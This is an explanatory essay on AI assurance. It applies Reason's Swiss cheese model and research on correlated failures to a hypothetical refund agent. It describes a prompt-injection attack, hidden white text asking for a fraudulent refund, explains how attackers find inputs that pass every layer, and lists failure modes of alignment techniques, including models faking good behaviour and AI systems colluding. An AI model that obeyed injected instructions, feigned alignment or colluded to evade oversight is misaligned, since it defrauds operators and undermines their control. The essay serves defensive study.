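# Layered defences and the gradual erosion of safety norms in the assurance of AI systems

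## What it means to assure an AI system in use

Assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers developed its methods over decades in industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power, aviation, railways and defence. Since about 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been borrowing from those methods, as companies give AI systems jobs in which a mistake can lose money, expose private data or injure someone.

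The words "for a stated use" matter because a system's hazards lie in its surroundings, and nobody can judge its safety without knowing them. A language model may be safe when it drafts birthday greetings but unsafe when it has access to a company's bank account. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes this point with an example from aviation. The US regulator certifies whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

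### What a deployment consists of

An AI model is the component of an AI system that has learned from data and computes an output from an input, such as text. People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Deploying a system means making it available for its intended use, whether to the public or inside one company.

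In a hypothetical example, an online clothing shop installs an AI system to handle refunds. A customer writes to say that a coat arrived torn. The system reads the email, looks up the order, checks the request against the returns policy, refunds the money and sends a reply.

The shop rents the model from an AI company and runs it inside software that engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its place in a task and affects things outside itself. The tools are connections to other systems (here the order database, the payment service and the mailbox), and permissions set what the system may do with each. The arrangement also includes two clerks, who handle the awkward cases, and a manager, who is responsible for all of it.

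Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can leave even a well-trained model open to exploitation. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) define the system more broadly, to include its human operators. The broader definition is better for assurance, because an operator too busy to read what they approve is as real a weakness as a bug in the code.

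The refund system is an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human oversight. If a chatbot misread the returns policy, it would give the customer a wrong answer, but a clerk could still catch the mistake before the shop paid. The agent makes the payment itself. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that a failing agent can do more harm than other AI systems because humans have fewer chances to intervene. The harm also grows with the number of requests. Suppose the agent handles 4,000 requests a day and wrongly pays one in 200, at an average of £60. The shop loses £1,200 a day across 20 refunds, none of which looks odd by itself.

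### Hazards, incidents and the case for safety

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. If the refund agent can send any sum to any bank card without a second check, that is a hazard, even on a day when every payment is correct.

An incident is an event in which harm actually happens. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) that covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a refund paid to a fraudster is an incident.

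A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the agent proposes a refund of £9,000 on a £90 order, and a clerk spots the extra zeros. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards", a term they use for both events and circumstances. The engineers' narrower usage is more helpful for explaining accidents because it distinguishes a standing weakness from the event that exposed it.

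A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Regulators moved from prescribing measures to setting goals, and operators had to show how they met those goals. The shop's safety case might claim that the agent is acceptably safe for refunds of up to £500 to customers in Britain. Narrower claims would support it: the agent can pay only the buyer, a clerk sees every large refund, and staff can stop the agent within a minute. The evidence would be the payment tool's code, the approval records and a timed drill.

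Safety engineers disagree with AI developers about how to use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on release, when a developer argues that its tests found nothing dangerous. In the older industries, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and stays in use until the system retires. Engineers trust an aeroplane because of the choices they made throughout its development, not only because its test flights did not crash.

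Safety cases have critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation is lacking. They also accept that producing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, a danger identified in the review of the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. A finished safety case is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has tried hard to find flaws in it.

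A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical commitment might be not to release a model that can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the same report's caution that "real-world evidence of their effectiveness remains limited".

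The shop cannot rely much on its supplier's framework, which concerns catastrophic uses of the model and has little relevance to refunds. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the maker of a general-purpose model does not know where others will install it, so whoever builds the application has to find the hazards.

### The layers around the refund agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will process, so that the model follows them as if its operator had written them. It affects almost every agent that reads text from strangers. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them.

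Suppose a fraudster buys a £30 scarf from the shop and then emails a complaint. Below the complaint, the fraudster adds an instruction in white text on a white background to refund £900 to a different card. Several safeguards lie between that email and the shop's money. Each is a layer of defence, which should stop a hazard from causing harm if the layers before it fail. Using several layers so that no single failure leads to harm is called defence in depth.

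The first defence is the developer's training of the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in a customer's message. This makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. The second defence is filtering inputs and outputs. One program scans incoming email for hidden text before the model receives it, and another checks replies for details such as a different customer's address. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. He advises them to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds, and to reconsider using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too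 high.

Limited permissions follow that advice. The shop's payment tool sends money only to the card that paid for the order, and never more than the order cost. Both rules are ordinary code that the model's output cannot change, so the £900 refund fails here even if the model has followed the hidden instruction. Casper and colleagues call the principle least privilege, meaning that an agent should have only the capabilities its current task requires. David C passes on a stricter version, in which a model processing someone's text drops to that person's privileges. Since a customer can request a refund but not grant one, a clerk or conventional software would then have to authorise every payment, and the shop would save less labour than it hoped.

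The fourth layer is an isolated environment, often called a sandbox. The agent runs on a machine that can reach only the order database, the payment service and the mailbox on the company's network. Casper and colleagues report a lesson from Anthropic's coding agent that isolation has to cover both files and network connections, because a compromised agent can use whichever one is open to get around the other. The fifth layer is human approval. A clerk must approve any refund above £200, and this layer is only as good as the clerk's attention. Casper and colleagues cite research on attacks that wear reviewers down until they approve without looking.

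Monitoring runs continuously. The shop logs every message, tool call and payment, and an alert goes off when refunds rise well above their usual level. An attacker usually needs several tries, as David C points out, so a run of failed payment requests can be an early sign of an attack. The monitor has to be separate from the agent, since an agent that has gone wrong cannot be relied on to report its own faults. If an alert proves genuine, incident response begins, and staff stop the agent, freeze pending payments, recover what they can and tell the customers affected. The last layer is outside review, in which testers who do not report to the shop's manager attack the system under realistic conditions and check that the other seven layers work as the shop believes.

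Lists of this kind vary with the system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sets out a minimum that overlaps heavily with the shop's: a safety-trained model, filtering, sandboxed tools, full logs, and mandatory human review of irreversible actions. It adds signatures on messages between agents and controls on what an agent stores in memory. The refund agent needs neither, because it works alone and keeps no memory from one customer to the next.

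### Why AI assurance borrows from older industries

Engineers of critical systems conventionally write down what the system must do and what it must never do, build it to that specification, and then verify that it does what the specification requires. Verification depends on knowing how the system works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom possible for learned behaviour. The rules that the refund agent's model uses to tell a torn coat from a worn one emerged as training adjusted billions of numbers, and nobody wrote them. The specification is also hard to write, because "treat reasonable complaints generously" does not reduce to a list of cases.

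Testing cannot fill the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Aircraft makers meet the standard by combining tests with a near-complete understanding of the design, which a learned model does not offer. The shop does not need a failure rate anywhere near that low, but it faces people who choose their emails to find the failures its tests missed. Test results are also an unreliable guide to behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap", and adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

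AI models also change faster than airliner types, which may fly for decades with modest alterations. Anthropic says of its own models that "a single generation can meaningfully shift what agents are able to do". If the shop's supplier replaces the model in March, the January tests were run on a model the shop no longer uses.

Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight can offer lessons for AI even though it lacks their main advantage, thorough verification, because their accidents have rarely come from failures there. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification. The failures came earlier, in deciding what the system had to withstand, and sometimes in the organisations around it. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. These industries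 therefore have long experience of two problems that AI shares: how to put simple, well-understood safeguards around a component that might fail, and how capable organisations come to overlook a danger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their methods fit general-purpose models poorly, because the setting is unknown. This matters much less for a deployment like the shop's, where the setting is a mailbox, a database and a payment service.

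Suppose that in January the shop discovers it has paid out £40,000 for coats that nobody returned. The filter had missed a new way of hiding text. Someone had raised the approval limit from £200 to £500 to get through the Christmas rush. An alert had gone off every day since November, and the staff had muted it. Two accounts of how accidents happen could explain the loss. In the psychologist James Reason's layered-defence model, harm follows when weaknesses in successive layers line up, which would mean the shop's defences failed together. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account, the normalisation of deviance, a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet, which would mean the shop's people had stopped treating the warning signs as warnings.

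## The layered-defence model of accidents

James Reason, of the University of Manchester, studied small mistakes before he studied disasters. As Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), he was making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s when his cat howled to be fed, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the slip was not random, because he was doing two similar tasks at once, and he spent years collecting slips like it. In the 1980s he turned to accidents such as the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where the last person's mistake explained very little. He developed his layered-defence model from that work.

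### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguishes two ways people contribute to a disaster. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots, train drivers and control-room operators. Latent failures are earlier decisions or actions, mostly by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, whose damage lies dormant until something triggers it. Reason later changed the term to latent conditions, on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can leave a weakness behind without being a mistake. For example, a shop may sensibly buy an email filter built for English, but the filter becomes a weakness if the shop later starts selling in Poland.

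One of Reason's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. The latent failures included a crew that was too small and overworked, and managers who pressed hard for punctual docking at Dover. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock acted as a local trigger by leaving the ship low at the bow. Reason argues that in such disasters each cause is necessary but none is sufficient.

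Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body and cause disease only when combined with stress or a toxin. He therefore expected accidents to be more likely in systems with more latent failures, and senior people to have more opportunity than junior people to create those failures. He also expected that an inspector with enough access could find latent failures in advance, even though nobody can foresee every trigger, so he wanted safety specialists to focus on finding the failures.

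Reason's numerical evidence came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had traced 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. He concluded that people had created at least 92% of the causes but that operators had initiated only about 8%. The 8% matches the share that the institute attributed to failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52% of causes it classed as human performance problems), which is a narrow count of operator error. Adding every case of missing knowledge and miscommunication would raise it only to about 21%.

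Reason set out the full Swiss cheese model in *Human error* (2000), a *British Medical Journal* article that shares its main title with his 1990 book. Hazardous technologies have many defences, including alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. Reason likened each to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Active failures make short-lived holes, while latent conditions make long-lasting ones and also produce the fatigue, time pressure and understaffing that lead to active failures.

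The clothing shop's £40,000 loss involved both kinds of hole. A tired clerk who approves a refund without reading it opens a hole for a few seconds. The raised approval limit left every refund between £200 and £500 without a human check until somebody lowered it again.

### From overlapping planes to slices of cheese

Reason and Wreathall drew the first version of the model on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall sketched overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Reason was then writing *Human Error*, whose seventh chapter, *Latent errors and systems disasters*, identifies latent errors as the greatest threat to a complex system. The version he published in 1990 has five planes: senior decision-makers, line management, preconditions (such as skilled staff and reliable equipment), productive activities and defences. Only the last plane consists of safeguards, so a bad decision at the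 top passes through the ordinary parts of a productive organisation before reaching them.

Reason kept revising his diagram of the model. In 1993 he added a direct path from management decisions to the defences, because he had learned from accident reports such as Challenger's that a catastrophe can happen without any front-line error. His 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, contains two diagrams, which Hopkins (2023) reproduces in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. The simpler one is a row of slices, with some holes marked as active failures and others as latent conditions. The fuller one adds a triangle under the row and traces each hole down through unsafe acts and workplace conditions to the organisation.

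Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, came up with the Swiss cheese image. Reason used it in the 2000 article for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than aviation or nuclear staff did. The drawing in that article has no triangle and does not mark which holes are latent. It became the best-known version, and it changed the meaning of a layer. Management was a layer in the 1990 version, but in the 2000 version every layer is a safeguard, and management is one of the things that make holes. Anyone who mixes the versions will count a training department twice, as a layer and as the cause of a hole in another layer.

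Wreathall's planes came from defence in depth as nuclear engineers practised it, with back-up cooling, systems that trip automatically at set pressures and temperatures, and sealed structures. Reason's model extends this design principle to people and organisations, and explains why systems designed this way still fail. It also includes a drawback of layers that the principle alone does not. Reason warned in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it. If the shop's payment tool blocks every fraudulent refund, the staff may not learn for months that the email filter in front of it has stopped working.

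### A picture, a method and a claim about probability

People use the model for three purposes, and its standing differs in each. One is teaching, where the picture is simple enough for anyone to understand. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for healthcare quality, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of a patient. The slices include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that someone signs the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second check in the operating room.

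People who are comfortable with the Swiss cheese model may not agree on what it means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested this by showing the diagram without explanation to health professionals who already felt comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure. Only half correctly read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Most agreed that closing a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding a barrier, which is the main lesson designers take from the model.

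On its own, the layered-defence model does not show an investigator where to look. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann supplied a checklist, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which they first built from military aviation accidents. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* describes its four levels. An investigator starts with what the front-line staff did and works back up through the organisation.

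| Level | What the investigator looks for | What might turn up in the shop's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by workers | Staff muted the refund alert |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The workers' condition, their surroundings, personal factors | Tired clerks, and an alert that had gone off every day since November |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, known problems left uncorrected, violations by supervisors | The manager raised the approval limit and knew about the muted alert |
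| Organisational influences | Resources, culture, processes | No money for extra clerks at Christmas |

The levels resemble the first four planes of the 1990 drawing, but none corresponds to the fifth, the defences. An investigator could record the email filter's failure only as part of the clerks' surroundings, although it was the first thing to go wrong. The system suits aviation, where investigators usually need to explain why a trained crew acted as it did. Anyone using it on an AI deployment would need a separate list of the technical safeguards and how each performed.

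The third use is a claim about probability. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, takes from Reason the idea that an attack's chance of getting through is the product of the layers' individual failure probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the layers fail independently, and Reason did not assert that they do. He did write in 1990 that an isolated unsafe act will almost never penetrate a well-protected system, but in 2000 he wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurrent patterns. Hopkins, who defends the model, says that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, not because something extremely improbable occurred.

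Some critics attribute the same assumption to Reason. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, calls his model outdated because it treats failure as random. The criticism fits *CivicShield* better than it fits Reason, though his description of holes that "momentarily line up" helps explain that reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". Reason's model does not quantify this either, so a safety case that cites it to support a failure rate still has no evidence for the number.

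### Objections and replies

Several researchers, including Shappell and Wiegmann, have complained that the picture never defines a hole. It does not show users how to relate slices and holes to the valves, rosters and software of a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the looseness is useful because a regulator, an engineer and a manager can discuss one drawing even though each reads it a little differently. A stricter drawing might have reached fewer of them. This justifies using the model in a meeting, but a safety case needs to describe each hole specifically enough for someone to fix it. The shop can act on "no person checks refunds between £200 and £500" but not on "there may be holes in human approval".

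Critics who call the model linear make two different complaints, which deserve separate answers. One comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who calls it a new edition of the domino model that H. W. Heinrich proposed in the 1930s, in which each event knocks over the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still classes both models as chains of events. Hopkins replies, convincingly, that the fall of one domino is sufficient to bring down the next, whereas when one of Reason's barriers fails, the next normally holds. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient.

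Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, makes the subtler point that causes and effects act on each other. If the shop's filter catches nearly all fraud, the clerks hardly ever see a bad request, so they begin to read less and approve faster. The success of one layer has then widened the hole in another, which an arrow through a row of slices cannot show. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the model is systemic because it takes in the whole organisation, up to its senior managers. That is true, but it uses "systemic" in a different sense and does not answer Hollnagel's point. Reason did draw feedback arrows in a 1995 version, which he soon abandoned.

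A related objection is that the picture is static. Safeguard's *Pure reason*, an article in a New Zealand safety magazine, credits the model with lasting virtues but finds that it explains almost nothing about how defences wear away. Reason once drew a small mouse nibbling at a slice, which acknowledged the problem without explaining it. *Hot cheese* proposes a replacement for healthcare, partly because critics had found the original too static. Reason's text does describe the holes as moving, but it says much less about why they might grow steadily, as the shop's did between November and January. Diane Vaughan's account is about that gradual change.

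Reason himself worried that investigators would chase managerial causes without limit, and wrote in the 1997 book that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. Mark Young and colleagues warned in 2004 of a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when an ordinary human error had been the main cause. Hopkins concedes that any accident has infinitely many causes without which it would not have happened, including the injured worker's decision to come in that day. He keeps only those that somebody can control. This rule helps, but a board of directors can control nearly everything, so an investigator also has to judge which change would prevent the most harm for its cost. In the shop's case, a sensible place to stop might be the rule about who may raise the approval limit.

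The hardest objection to answer is that the model fits any accident once it has happened. Reason admitted that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. Provan and Rae, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, respond on their podcast that an academic could hardly offer a worse excuse. Hopkins argues that investigators need to learn what would have prevented the last accident, not to make predictions, and that hindsight helps them do this, though it is unfair when used to assign blame.

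Reason had set a stricter test in his 1990 paper. He wrote that the comparison between latent failures and pathogens would fail if people could identify the failures only after an accident. He wanted a general set of warning signs, measured in advance and clearly connected to accident rates across many kinds of system. Researchers can test whether such signs exist, even if they cannot test the picture itself. Accident reports are not enough for this, because they leave out the organisations that muted an alert and came to no harm. Until someone has compared those organisations with the ones that had accidents, an assessor can reasonably use the model to decide what to inspect, but not as proof that a weakness found this way would have led to an accident.

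Larouzee and Le Coze add that some of the critics had rival methods to sell. Reason and Wreathall also had methods to sell, and their consultancy worked for British Airways and BP. These commercial interests help explain why the dispute was so heated, but they have no bearing on who is right.

### What AI safety writers count as a layer

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside brought the Swiss cheese diagram to a wide AI audience in 2023 with *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The slices in their version were safety culture, red teaming (staged attacks by friendly testers), cyberdefence, anomaly detection and transparency. The list mixes an organisation's habits with its technical tools, much as Reason's early drawings did.

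Later writers have mostly kept the technical slices. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended, as slices. It contrasts layering them with finding one extremely dependable technique, and argues that no known technique is dependable enough. However, the techniques may share failures, a possibility raised in the paper's subtitle, in which case stacking them would achieve less than it seems to.

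The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* sorts the layers into safeguards applied in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release. The 2026 edition keeps that scheme and includes a Swiss cheese diagram. Its examples, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and marking AI-made content so that investigators can trace it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the report also stresses society's ability to absorb harm and recover, which is beyond a developer's control. Upstream causes such as deadlines and staffing, which Reason thought mattered most, do not appear among these layers.

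*Deep Ignorance* (2025) has the narrowest definition of a layer. It treats the Swiss cheese model as another name for defence in depth, and both of its layers are inside a single AI model. The first is the removal of dangerous material from the training data, and the second is circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it moves towards a harmful answer. Together they made models robust to attacks that supply dangerous examples in the prompt, and more resistant to attacks on the model's internal signals. But adding circuit-breaking improved resistance to tampering with the model itself only slightly, if at all.

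*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) would not count these as two layers. It calls a single model a "donut", one slice with one large hole, and says that further training only narrows the hole. It also advises against using a model to guard itself, since a prompt that fools the model once may fool it again. If the shop's email filter is the refund agent's own model running under a second set of instructions, *Deep Ignorance*'s way of counting might treat the filter as an extra layer, but a fraudster who finds the right wording could get past both the filter and the agent with one email.

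## When several layers fail together

Reason's diagram shows that holes can line up but gives no way to calculate how often they will. Designers usually estimate this with the product rule, as in CivicShield, by multiplying the layers' miss rates. A layer's miss rate is the share of hazardous events it fails to stop. If the clothing shop has three layers and each misses 10% of fraudulent emails, then by this rule one fraudulent email in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

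The rule works only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the next layer is equally likely to fail whether or not the first one has. Layers often share a weakness, and then if one fails, the next is much more likely to fail too. In a common-cause failure, several layers fail for the same reason. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The Christmas rush may have been a common cause at the shop, if it led the staff both to raise the approval limit and to mute the alert.

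The miss rates of individual layers don't determine how often the layers fail together. If two layers miss 10% and 5% of events and fail independently, 0.5% of events get past both. If the better layer misses only events that the other also misses, 5% get past both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses these figures to show that the joint miss rate can vary tenfold while each layer's accuracy stays the same.

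### Hard inputs

Layers can fail together even when different people built them without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the computer takes the majority answer. The hope was that different teams would make different mistakes.

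Take a single input, x. Some share of all the programs that programmers might write would fail on it, and Eckhardt and Lee call that share θ(x). Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describes it as the input's difficulty. If you pick two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail in use is the average of θ² over all the inputs that arrive. With E standing for that average, the definition of variance gives:

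E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product rule's answer. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the product rule's answer is too low.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so the product rule gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true figure is 26%, because both coins are always under the same condition.

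The shop's emails could differ much more than that. Suppose 5% of fraudulent emails are in Polish and the shop built all three layers with English in mind, so each misses 90% of the Polish ones. Each layer must then miss about 5.8% of the rest to keep its overall miss rate at 10%. All three layers miss 0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³, or about 3.7% of fraudulent emails. That is 37 times the product rule's figure, and almost all of the missed emails are in Polish.

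| Number of layers | Fraud that passes if all emails are equally hard | Fraud that passes if 5% are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1.7% |

Ten layers with this shared weakness do worse than two independent ones, because each layer changes the mix of emails reaching the next. Polish emails are 5% of the fraud that reaches the first layer but 45% of what gets past it. The second layer therefore misses 44% of the fraud it receives, and the third misses 84%, even though its seller could truthfully tell the shop that it catches 90% of fraud on its own.

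Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population, whereas an email filter and a clerk are quite different. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a version of the result for two unlike parties, one that introduces a flaw and one that should catch it. The same algebra applies to any two layers. Their joint miss rate is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive if inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. If each layer is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair misses less often than the product rule predicts.

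Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the layers failed independently. A ratio of one means independence, and the first two layers in the Polish example have a ratio of 4.4. An assessor can find the ratio by running the same known frauds through both layers and counting how many pass both, which separate test reports for each layer don't show.

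The consequences can be worse when several programs vote on a result. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. If some inputs are harder than others, with a plausible spread of difficulty, it would take seventeen programs. And if most programs fail on a certain input, adding more voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely. A row of safeguards does not have this problem as long as any one of them can stop the hazard and adding one does not weaken the others.

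### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the engineer who later criticised Reason's model, tested independence directly. They gave the same specification to nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student's program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

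Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 127 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. One fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had misled anybody. Some parts of the problem were hard, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's θ.

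Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called its programming process casual, its acceptance tests inadequate and its problem too small. In their own experiment they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specification had prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

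Their best evidence was confirmation by a NASA group led by Eckhardt, which included one of the critics. The group analysed 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Both sides reasonably complained about the use of students, and neither had tested professionals.

Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed otherwise. By their figures, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, but an engineer who had used the product rule to predict the failure rate would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly 40.

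### Attackers and chance

Both the theory and the experiment assume that inputs arrive at random. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that each input is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The assumption suits a flight computer responding to the weather, but not a system facing fraudsters, who search for weak points in its software.

In the Polish example, one email in twenty is hard by chance, and 3.7% of fraud gets through. A fraudster who notices that Polish works will send only Polish emails, and 0.9³, or 73%, of them will get through. The layers are unchanged, but the 3.7% average holds only when one email in twenty is hard.

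A weakness that rarely appears by chance can also be exploited repeatedly once someone finds it. If only one email in 100,000 would pass every layer, 4,000 requests a day would produce one by chance about every 25 days. A test with 10,000 random emails would have less than a one in ten chance of including one. But a fraudster who found such an email could send it a hundred times that afternoon.

Even independent layers offer less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Layers still help, because they force an attacker to make more attempts, which the shop's monitoring may detect. But the shop needs to know the miss rate on the worst email an attacker can find. Its cap on refunds is valuable because it applies whatever the email contains.

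Shared components make the attacker's search easier. Ghanem points out that anything several roles have in common, such as training data or a base model, is also a common target. The shop might buy its filter and its agent from two companies and later discover that both companies had built on the same model.

### What alignment techniques have in common

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked how far this problem affects alignment techniques, including some that developers have not yet put into practice. They began with the two extremes. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all ten fail together once in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. To see which extreme is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked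 seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

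The other four would require more change or work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal signals associated with concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

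| Condition | Techniques that might fail, according to Dung and Mai's summary |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
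| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

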